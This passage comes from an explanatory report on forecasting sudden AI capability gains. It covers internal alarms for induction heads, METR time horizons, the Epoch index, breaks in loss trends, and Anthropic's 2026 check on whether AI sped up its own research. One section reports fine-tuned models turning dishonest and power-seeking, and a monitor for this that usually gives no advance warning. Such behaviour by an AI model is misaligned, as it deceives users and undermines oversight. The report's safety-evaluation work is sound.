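Howe compared this with a rule based on training loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. The loss rule had the same rank correlation, 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off too late. A high correlation doesn't prove that a signal gives any warning, because a rule that detects a change while it is happening can also rank the runs accurately. Early improvements in copying had almost no correlation with the timing (−0.03).

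All 30 runs gained the ability within 1,750 steps of each other, so always guessing the middle of that range would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. The alarm still allowed a much narrower forecast. Howe used half of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within it in all 15 of the others.

Howe then finalized the rule and published it before training any new networks. In the first blind test, with wider networks and less repetition, the interval contained the true time in all 10 runs. In the second, with a different artificial language, it did so in 9 of 10, the rate expected of a 90% interval.

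The fixed warning of 975 steps depended on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between the alarm and the ability about 2.3 times as long. But across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm went off at a similar fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 84% and a range of 74% to 90%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a multiple of the step at which the alarm goes off. If that is step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,950, and almost certainly between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule held in all five runs of a third blind test, which used a new learning rate.

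Nobody knows why the fraction is so stable. The warning is limited because the alarm typically stays silent for the first five-sixths of the time the ability takes to appear.

Public language models provide some support, since in three families of them the earlier head appeared before the ability to copy. OLMo 2 had the head but could not copy after 1 billion training tokens, and it could copy by the 21-billion-token checkpoint. Researchers can't use these models to test forecasts for individual runs, because the developers released only one run for each set of settings. All five Pythia models that Howe examined gained the ability at the same checkpoint.

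### Runs that can never gain the ability

Among runs that never gain the ability, the false-alarm rate is the share in which the alarm goes off. If every run in an experiment gains the ability, nobody can calculate that rate, and a useless alarm can look perfect. For example, an alarm that always goes off at the first step would catch every case and give the longest possible warning.

Researchers therefore need runs in which the ability cannot appear. A run that stopped early doesn't work, because the ability might have appeared with more training and the alarm might have been right. Howe made 15 networks that could not develop induction heads, ten by removing all repetition from their training text and five by giving them only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15, or in six more during the first two blind tests.

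Howe suspected this result might be too favourable, because in the first language the earlier head was of little use unless the text repeated. So Howe designed another language in which knowing the previous token helped to predict the next one even without repetition. In 10 runs where the network could never learn to copy, the simple alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, because the head had formed for a different purpose.

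A stricter rule solved the problem by requiring both the earlier head and a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. It never triggered an alarm in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs that gained the ability, it predicted their order perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen the rule before seeing these results.

Howe recorded no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs when using the right rule for each language. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 9%. If dangerous abilities were rare, a rate that high could produce more false alarms than real ones. For example, if 5 runs in 100 gained a dangerous ability and the alarm caught all five, there would also be eight or nine false alarms.

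### Earlier warning or fewer false alarms

Lowering an alarm's threshold gives earlier warning but causes more false alarms. Adding a second condition can reduce them, as it did in Howe's experiment, but it also creates another way for the alarm to fail.

Howe found an example in 466 runs of grokking, the delayed learning described earlier. On an image task, a rule that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, with few false alarms. One of those signals was the overall size of the network's parameters. When Howe changed the training so that parameter size no longer tracked progress, the warning collapsed. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it gave more false alarms on runs that only looked promising.

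This is a problem for a company that changes its training methods with every model, because an alarm adjusted to avoid false alarms on the last model may miss a real jump on the next one. Howe did better with a rule whose limits came from earlier research into how grokking works. That rule still gave 12,400 steps of warning after the change. On a set of arithmetic runs, though, no rule could keep false alarms below 5%. Some blocked runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs showed before improving.

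An accurate alarm may also give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a change in behaviour rather than a new ability. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers tracked the internal activity of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking.

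Their monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. But of the 24 runs that became dangerous, four got a warning before the behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 got one at the same checkpoint and four got one afterwards. The median lead time was zero steps. Such a monitor uses few resources and can help decide which checkpoints need full testing, but in most of these runs it wouldn't have given anyone time to prepare.

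Nghiem and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The safe answers changed the models' internal activity by up to 72% as much as the dangerous ones, yet the monitor wrongly flagged less than 1% of safe checkpoints. The monitor worked poorly on some new models. On one with 14 billion parameters, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers recalibrated it on that model, and it still missed 16% afterwards.

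### What is missing for dangerous abilities

Howe's experiments show that there can be advance information about a sudden change and that a forecaster can use it. They tested one simple ability in tiny networks, and the same person designed and scored the tests. Howe says they don't show that the method works on frontier models.

The biggest obstacle is that researchers don't know the mechanism behind most dangerous abilities. They know which head comes before an induction head because they have analyzed the parts of working examples. Nobody has a comparable description of how a model plans a long cyberattack or solves an unfamiliar problem in a biology laboratory. Such abilities may not depend on a single circuit. A part that many skills share would tend to cause false alarms, as the earlier head did in Howe's second language.

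These methods also would not warn a company about an ability that nobody had thought to look for, because each has to be set up for a specific ability. PassUntil requires a way to mark each answer, fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and an internal alarm requires a particular circuit to monitor.

A frontier developer may also do only one full-size run with a given recipe, so it can't measure how much the timing varies between runs or how often an alarm is wrong. Howe could train dozens of networks on a single graphics card, and the forecasting network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* learned from 144 training runs. As Howe recommends, the developer could train small models without the data an ability depends on and check that the alarm doesn't go off, but it would have to assume that the larger model behaves the same way.

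Changes in training methods can make older measurements misleading, even when they cover many models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores that finished models reach for a given amount of pretraining computation, then checked the estimates against later models. The estimates held up well on four of six tests. On hard maths problems, the best scores kept rising for the same amount of pretraining. Models also scored well below the best finished models on such tasks before the later stages of training. An early signal measured only in pretraining could therefore miss much of the improvement.

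Repeated sampling is the easiest of these methods to use on a frontier model because it needs neither a known circuit nor dozens of training runs. A company could save the state of a simulated cyberattack just before its hardest step and let each new model try that step thousands of times. A rise from one success in 10,000 to one in 100 would give the company advance warning, even if no model had yet completed the attack. Repeated sampling would provide little information about a step that every model still failed on every try, and the step might be harder or easier for a model that had to reach it by itself.

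## How a break in a trend can depend on the measure used

Analysts who want to know whether AI progress in general has sped up use summary curves, which reduce each model's results on many tasks to a single number and plot it against the model's release date. The two best known are the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both have risen faster since 2024, but a curve can steepen either because models are improving faster or because of how analysts constructed the number.

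### The time horizon

The time horizon measures an AI model by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person. METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR times several engineers on each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, METR relied on an expert's estimate. Each model then tries each task, typically eight times, and a computer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The time the model takes doesn't count.

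For each model, METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and t is the human time for the task. METR picks the values of h and β that best match the model's results. Because σ(0) is 0.5, the model should succeed half the time on tasks of length h, so h is its 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are simply h/t. A model with a horizon of one hour then has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 15-minute task, and odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, on a four-hour task. For any β, the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

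The time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Each attempt is still scored as pass or fail, but even a weak model has a horizon, perhaps of a few seconds, so the measure avoids the long flat stretch that exact match produces.

In March 2026 METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

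Other reasonable choices affect the estimate about as much. Leaving out the tasks METR has published cut the same model's horizon to just over seven hours. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Some of these errors affect neighbouring models in the same way, so the ratio of two horizons is probably more reliable than either horizon alone. Even so, a single doubling of the horizon between two frontier models is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

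### How steady gains become fast growth

Long tasks usually consist of many steps, and this alone can make the horizon grow quickly. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, treats a task as n steps that are all necessary. Let p₁ be the probability of doing the first step well enough, p₂ the probability of doing the second well enough after succeeding at the first, and so on. Then

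P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = e^(−S)

where S is the sum of −ln p over all the steps. Each term is close to the chance of failing that step, if the chance is small. The model reaches its 50% horizon when S equals ln 2, or about 0.69. Unlike the formula for exact match, this one doesn't require independence, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account.

In the simplest case, every step has the same probability of success. The table shows how many steps a model can then manage.

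| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 92% | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 94% | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| 96% | 17.0 | 5.5 |
| 98% | 34.3 | 11.0 |

Each row adds two percentage points of reliability. The first gain lengthens the horizon by about a quarter, and the last doubles it. If models gained two points every six months, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, even though reliability improved at a constant rate. If the failure rate per step instead halved every seven months, the horizon would double about every seven months.

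Ududec wanted to explain why the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's data grow at the same rate, even though 80% reliability seems much harder to reach. In the table, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, so the two would form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. Ududec's full model is more flexible and lets S grow as a power of the number of steps. It removed a pattern of related errors between AI models that METR's curve had left. A similar pattern between tasks remained, which Ududec took as a sign that the full model is still wrong somewhere.

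The time-horizon curve may not show how much tasks of the same length differ. If success falls to 50% as tasks get longer and then levels off, it may be that a model that gets through the early steps rarely fails later, or that half of the long tasks contain a step the model can never do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) concludes that the time-horizon curve for METR's data can't separate such cases, but that repeated runs of the same task can.

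Nguyen and Fithian's figures suggest that a model's success depends heavily on differences between tasks other than their length. In METR's data, all of a model's runs at a given task had the same result 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if each run were independent and its chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. A 50% horizon therefore describes a mixture of tasks that the model nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails. A model with a ten-hour horizon may always complete one dangerous ten-hour task and always fail another.

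### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test can only distinguish between models for a few years. Early models all score near its floor, and later ones all score near its ceiling. Epoch AI built the ECI from nearly 40 benchmarks so that it could follow progress for longer. It assumes that a model's score on each test follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is its discrimination, meaning how steeply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

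Here is how the formula converts scores into capability when α is 1:

| Score on the test | Capability minus difficulty (C − D) |
|---|---|
| 27% | −1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 3 |

A rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 88% to 95%. On a test with an α of 2, each rise would count for half as much. Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties and discriminations together, by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models connect the tests they did take. Epoch AI then rescales the results to more convenient numbers, and GPT-5 scores about 150 on the final scale.

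The ECI in effect applies the metric critique to every test. When a test score stays low, shoots up and flattens out, the formula treats the S-shaped curve as the result of steady growth in capability. That removes jumps that come only from the test's floor and ceiling, but it could also remove a real jump. If a new ability appeared suddenly and a new test measured it, the fit could attribute the sharp rise in scores to the test's high discrimination instead of to a large gain in the model's capability.

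### Distances that depend on the scale

Some critics argue that neither the ECI nor the time horizon has meaningful intervals. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but there is no comparable reason to think ten ECI points represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

Epoch AI's choice of the logistic curve is a convention. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would change the gaps between models. The critics worry more about the tests. Developers design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, and many benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which recent models are particularly good at. By the critics' estimate, these newer tests have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. The fit can separate the effect of more discriminating tests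 from that of faster progress only by assuming that every test has a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores can be used to rank the models but not to measure the distances between them.

The time horizon is measured in real units with a real zero, but how large a jump looks still depends on the scale, because the time a person needs grows very steeply with a task's difficulty. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 of nearly 5 hours and Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about one and a half times as large as all the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 if measured in hours, but about a fifth as large if measured in doublings.

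Many findings don't depend on the scale. Opus 4.6 ranks above Opus 4.5 on both scales. If a company sets a capability threshold at a horizon of eight hours, models cross it on the same date whether the chart shows hours, doublings or any other measure that keeps the models in the same order. The number of months models took to get from one level to another also stays the same. But a company can't predict from the order alone when models will reach a new level, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another.

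A sharp break in a trend remains after conversion to another scale, provided the conversion is smooth. Suppose progress on one scale abruptly becomes seven times as fast. The conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, so the slope still rises sevenfold at that moment. Gradual acceleration can disappear, as when exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A change of scale can therefore create or remove a gentle bend, but it can produce a sharp break only if the conversion itself has a kink.

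### A flat stretch in METR's tasks

METR's scale appears to have something close to a kink. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to estimate how difficulty changes with the time a task takes humans. The curve could rise or stay level but not fall, and difficulty did not have to rise in proportion to the logarithm of that time.

Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement could raise a model's horizon from about 2 minutes to 30. Nguyen and Fithian compare a model with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon. The difference is almost two doublings on METR's chart,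 but in their results the two models had similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

The new method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did on all 12 measures tested. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original 95% ranges.

The researchers don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the models' underlying ability instead and rescaled it, the points were almost identical to METR's. The evidence for the long-run trend is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single jump within it. They also warn that there may be other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks. This matters more now than in 2024 because the strongest models' horizons have reached the long tasks, for which METR has the fewest examples and the least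 reliable human completion times.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses forecasting to test for a break in the trend. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They used each curve to predict later results, mainly those of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that only fits the noise in old data predicts later results badly.

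The analysis covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out long chains of thought before they answer. They showed both a level shift (a one-off step up) and a slope change (a lasting change in the rate of progress), with their line rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

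WeirdML showed no acceleration. The researchers suggest that developers haven't trained models for its setup, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. They also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Abilities that are harder to check, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work, may not have accelerated as much.

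Even among measures that show a break, its size and date differ. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. The trend also depends on how analysts group the models. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores rise by 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for others.

A frontier line takes the best model available at each date, from any company, so its shape also depends on who is in the lead. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), separated the ECI record by developer. The frontier's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025. In each case the slope roughly doubled. Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply benefited later from large-scale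 reinforcement learning. Directors who judged their own company's progress by the industry frontier could therefore have seen a break that had not happened at their company, or missed one that had.

METR's most recent results show faster growth again. In its original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. The horizon would triple in a year at the old rate and grow tenfold at the new one.

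A shorter doubling time doesn't by itself prove that research has sped up. In the table of steps, equal gains in reliability produced ever larger percentage gains in the horizon. But the cause may not matter much to someone concerned with what models can do on their own. If long tasks are the dangerous ones, a model that can complete tasks ten times as long is more dangerous even if the underlying progress was steady.

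### A break in loss but not in the indices

OpenAI's loss record is the clearest recent case of a trend break that looks different on two measures. It tracks the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code. Cotra and Denain calculated that loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026. But at the new rate of 0.156 a year, nine months of progress raise the typical probability that a model gives to the right token by about 12%.

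The exact ratio is very sensitive to the estimate of the earlier slope because that slope was so close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, the acceleration would be fourfold. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's analysis, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. It also reports no break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or METR's own composite index, the MCI.

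Noise is unlikely to be hiding a break in the ECI. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by about 10 points in nine months. If its slope had merely doubled in February, it would have gained another 10, and the 90% range for a model such as OpenAI's o3 is only about 3 points wide. A smooth conversion between the loss and ECI scales can't explain the difference either, because the break in loss is too sharp. So either something is wrong with the loss record, or loss and the indices measure different things.

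### Four explanations

AI models may now be speeding up the development of better ones. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR considers this the likely cause of most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, although Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This explanation doesn't fully account for OpenAI's loss record. If AI had sped up research across the company, the indices should have risen faster as well, unless the help was concentrated in pretraining. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of better training algorithms, developed with help from AI, as early as 2027, but most of that effect would come after the break.

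gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that Cotra and Denain should have considered a more ordinary cause, a backlog of improvements. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime and used computing power that had built up, loss would fall steeply for a while without any change in the pace of research. Outsiders usually estimate that a large training run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for another one. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations have to be better than this one.

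GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, supports this account. Mowshowitz points out that it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. OpenAI could therefore reach a much lower loss a year before the break, but the models it released next did not build on GPT-4.5. Part of the flat stretch reflects which models OpenAI chose to train and sell.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI is driving the research, the new slope could continue or get steeper. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, a better guide is the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, which is roughly a third of the recent rate.

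The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measured loss may explain the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small sample of text. A sample of one company's code is also narrow. A model trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, could predict that code better without being more capable in general.

OpenAI also replaced its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 50. If the old tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the new one splits it into 90, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.56, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If uncorrected, this change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early slope look too flat, but it couldn't have caused a drop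 in 2026, almost two years later.

On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers proposed that models also differ in how well they use additional output. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and some models gain much more from this than others. Techkoll reports that the researchers think improvements in this skill can raise benchmark results while the underlying model's loss barely changes. Models can write as much as they need for the ECI and the MCI, so both indices reflect this skill, but pretraining loss does not. On this account, OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mainly from better use of output, and its progress since then has come more from pretraining.

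This hypothesis fits the long flat stretch in loss very well. It fits the absence of a break in the indices less well, because two changes would have to roughly cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ECI rises by 14 points a year, 2 from pretraining and 12 from better use of output. If the contribution from pretraining suddenly jumps to 10, the index stays on its old line only if the other contribution drops to 4 at about the same time. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and computing power to pretraining from work on better use of output. It's also possible that another company's models were setting the frontier, so OpenAI's break didn't show up in it. Researchers could test the hypothesis by limiting every model to the same short output. If it is right, scores under that limit should follow loss much more closely and start rising faster in 2026.

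### Anthropic's loss curve and the limits of loss

Anthropic's record helps to separate these explanations. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different text, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

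The difference in the earlier years favours gw's account, since a backlog at OpenAI would flatten OpenAI's curve but not Anthropic's. There is also a hint of a speed-up at both companies in the same year, which one would expect if AI were helping with research everywhere. Both causes may well have contributed, but there are too few models from each company to tell how much each did.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining greatly raised the capability scores of Anthropic's models, including on the ECI, with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the ECI. At the index's recent rate, a gain of that size would take more than a year and a half, yet OpenAI released the two models less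 than a year apart.

This gap becomes a bigger problem if developers agree to limit loss, as OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned in response that companies held back in pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train, then move quickly once the limit was relaxed. Until then, a company could keep its loss at the limit and still release a model as far ahead of its predecessor as o3 was of GPT-4o.

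## Anthropic's 2026 models: telling a one-off jump from faster progress

In April 2026 a single Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above the company's previous trend. It was the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Seven months and several models later, Anthropic formally recognised that AI was speeding up its progress. People still disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

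### A step up and a steeper line

If a new result lands above a trend and the cause is not just measurement error, there are two simple possibilities. In a level shift, the trend steps up once and then continues at its old rate. In a slope change, it starts to rise faster and keeps doing so. If a capability index followed a straight line until date T, one formula covers both:

C(t) = a + b·t + s + g·(t − T), for t after T

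Here a + b·t is the old line, s is the size of the step and g is the extra slope. A pure level shift has g = 0, a pure slope change has s = 0, and a real series can combine the two. One new point shows only how far the model is above the old line. That distance equals s + g·(t − T), which gives one equation with two unknowns.

In the invented example below, an index rises by 1 point a month and the latest model scores 150. Two months later, a new model scores 158 instead of the expected 152.

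| Months since the last model on the old line | Old line | Level shift of 6 points | Slope change to 4 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 152 | 158 | 158 |
| 4 | 154 | 160 | 166 |
| 6 | 156 | 162 | 174 |
| 12 | 162 | 168 | 198 |

The level shift keeps the company six months ahead of its old schedule, while the slope change puts it three years ahead by the end of the first year. The next model's score, at month 4, would show which had happened unless the measurement error was large. A step followed by a 50% steeper slope would take longer to identify, because its scores would differ from those for a pure step by only 1 point at month 4 and 3 points at month 8.

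### A slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, discusses a capability threshold for models that speed up AI research. At the time, the threshold would be reached if a model could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic wanted to count only acceleration caused by AI, because new staff or more computing power can also speed up progress.

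Anthropic had previously used a set of research tasks to rule this out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not accelerate research much. By April, scores on the tasks had reached their ceiling. In one task, a model has to speed up a language-model training program. Anthropic considers a fourfold speed-up equivalent to four to eight hours of human work, and Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up.

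The company therefore looked at its overall rate of progress. If that rate hadn't increased, AI was probably not accelerating progress. To measure the rate, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Anthropic's data and Epoch AI's have only a few tests and models in common, so scores on the two indices aren't comparable.

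Anthropic included only the models that beat its own previous best score. It used each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

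The ratio varies so much partly because the method spreads the same jump over different lengths of time. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6 and about four and a half months after Opus 4.5. If a step of s points interrupts a line with slope b, and the later segment lasts d years, the apparent ratio is roughly

1 + s/(b·d)

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. A one-off jump of that size, with no change in slope, would give a ratio of about 2.1 over four and a half months and 3.6 over two months. The published range therefore shows a rise in April but is not evidence that progress had become permanently faster.

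The size of the jump was also uncertain, because most of the tests were too easy for the new model. In an index of this kind, small differences near full marks have a large effect. On a test of average discrimination, a rise from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the model's estimated capability before rescaling, while a rise from 96% to 98% adds 0.71. At that level, a few badly marked questions can change the result considerably. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests, and got wide error bars for Mythos Preview. It considered the choice of tests the greatest source of uncertainty.

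The company also recalculated the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether the newest model always appears to bend the trend. This could happen because few tests are hard enough to measure a model when it comes out, and its score may change as harder ones arrive. If every past model had appeared to bend the trend on its release date, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic concluded that the bend was there but its size varied significantly with the data and method.

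Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue, but it could still have written down what each possibility implied for the next model to beat Mythos Preview. By mid-July, the best score would have risen by about 4 points under a pure level shift, about 8 with the slope of 28.8, and about 18 with the slope of 67.4.

### Why Anthropic didn't attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its rate of progress. The most direct was that it had interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and found that they had made them without much help from the models available at the time. Anthropic said this was also the reason it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. External reviewers received more information, but other readers have to rely on the company's account.

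Another reason was that the bend reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any help from AI had come from earlier models. This is correct, and it limits the slope ratio's value as a warning, because the ratio can detect a model's effect on research only after that model has helped build another.

Anthropic had also surveyed technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold.

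That figure depends heavily on how researchers' time and computing power combine. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so making researchers four times as fast doubles the rate at which they improve algorithms. Overall progress also depends on growth in training computation, which AI doesn't necessarily speed up. Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of overall progress would take researchers working about four to nine times as fast, or perhaps ten times once they have made the easiest discoveries. On the same assumptions, the fourfold uplift from April would have sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, which is much closer to the threshold than a required uplift of 40 suggests.

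The last reason was that early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview seemed less significant after Anthropic investigated them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach specified by a person. Anthropic admitted that it had followed up only on positive claims, so this check would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

The decision rested mainly on judgement. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

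### Opus 4.7 and a very wide time horizon

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual error. This fits a level shift that applied to Mythos Preview but not to everything the company was building.

Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against a slope change. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't raise Anthropic's best score or affect the slope ratio. Staff also first got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, which probably left little time to use it to improve Opus 4.7 before that model's release in mid-April.

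METR's time horizon estimate didn't settle the question either. METR estimated that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Horizons had recently been doubling every three to four months, and that trend alone would have taken them from Opus 4.6's roughly 12 hours to between 17 and 19 hours by April. The result was compatible both with no jump and with a horizon about three times as long as the trend implied. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, and this wide interval is an early example.

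### A clearer jump in cyber capabilities

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its ability to attack software, not its score on a general index. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from around the same time, did about as well on many cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) combined about fifteen such tests into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so the trend would have reached its score around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

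One reason the gap between the models had been hard to see is that some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. The system card also includes results from early snapshots, one of which failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The April version was the first model to complete another difficult simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A company that tests only an early checkpoint could therefore miss much of a jump.

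Second, the models scored close to the maximum on many of the first tests used to compare them. Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, in all ten attempts at each. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, about 5% of the descriptions were too vague for a fair test, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. The difference between the models became clear once harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym were available.

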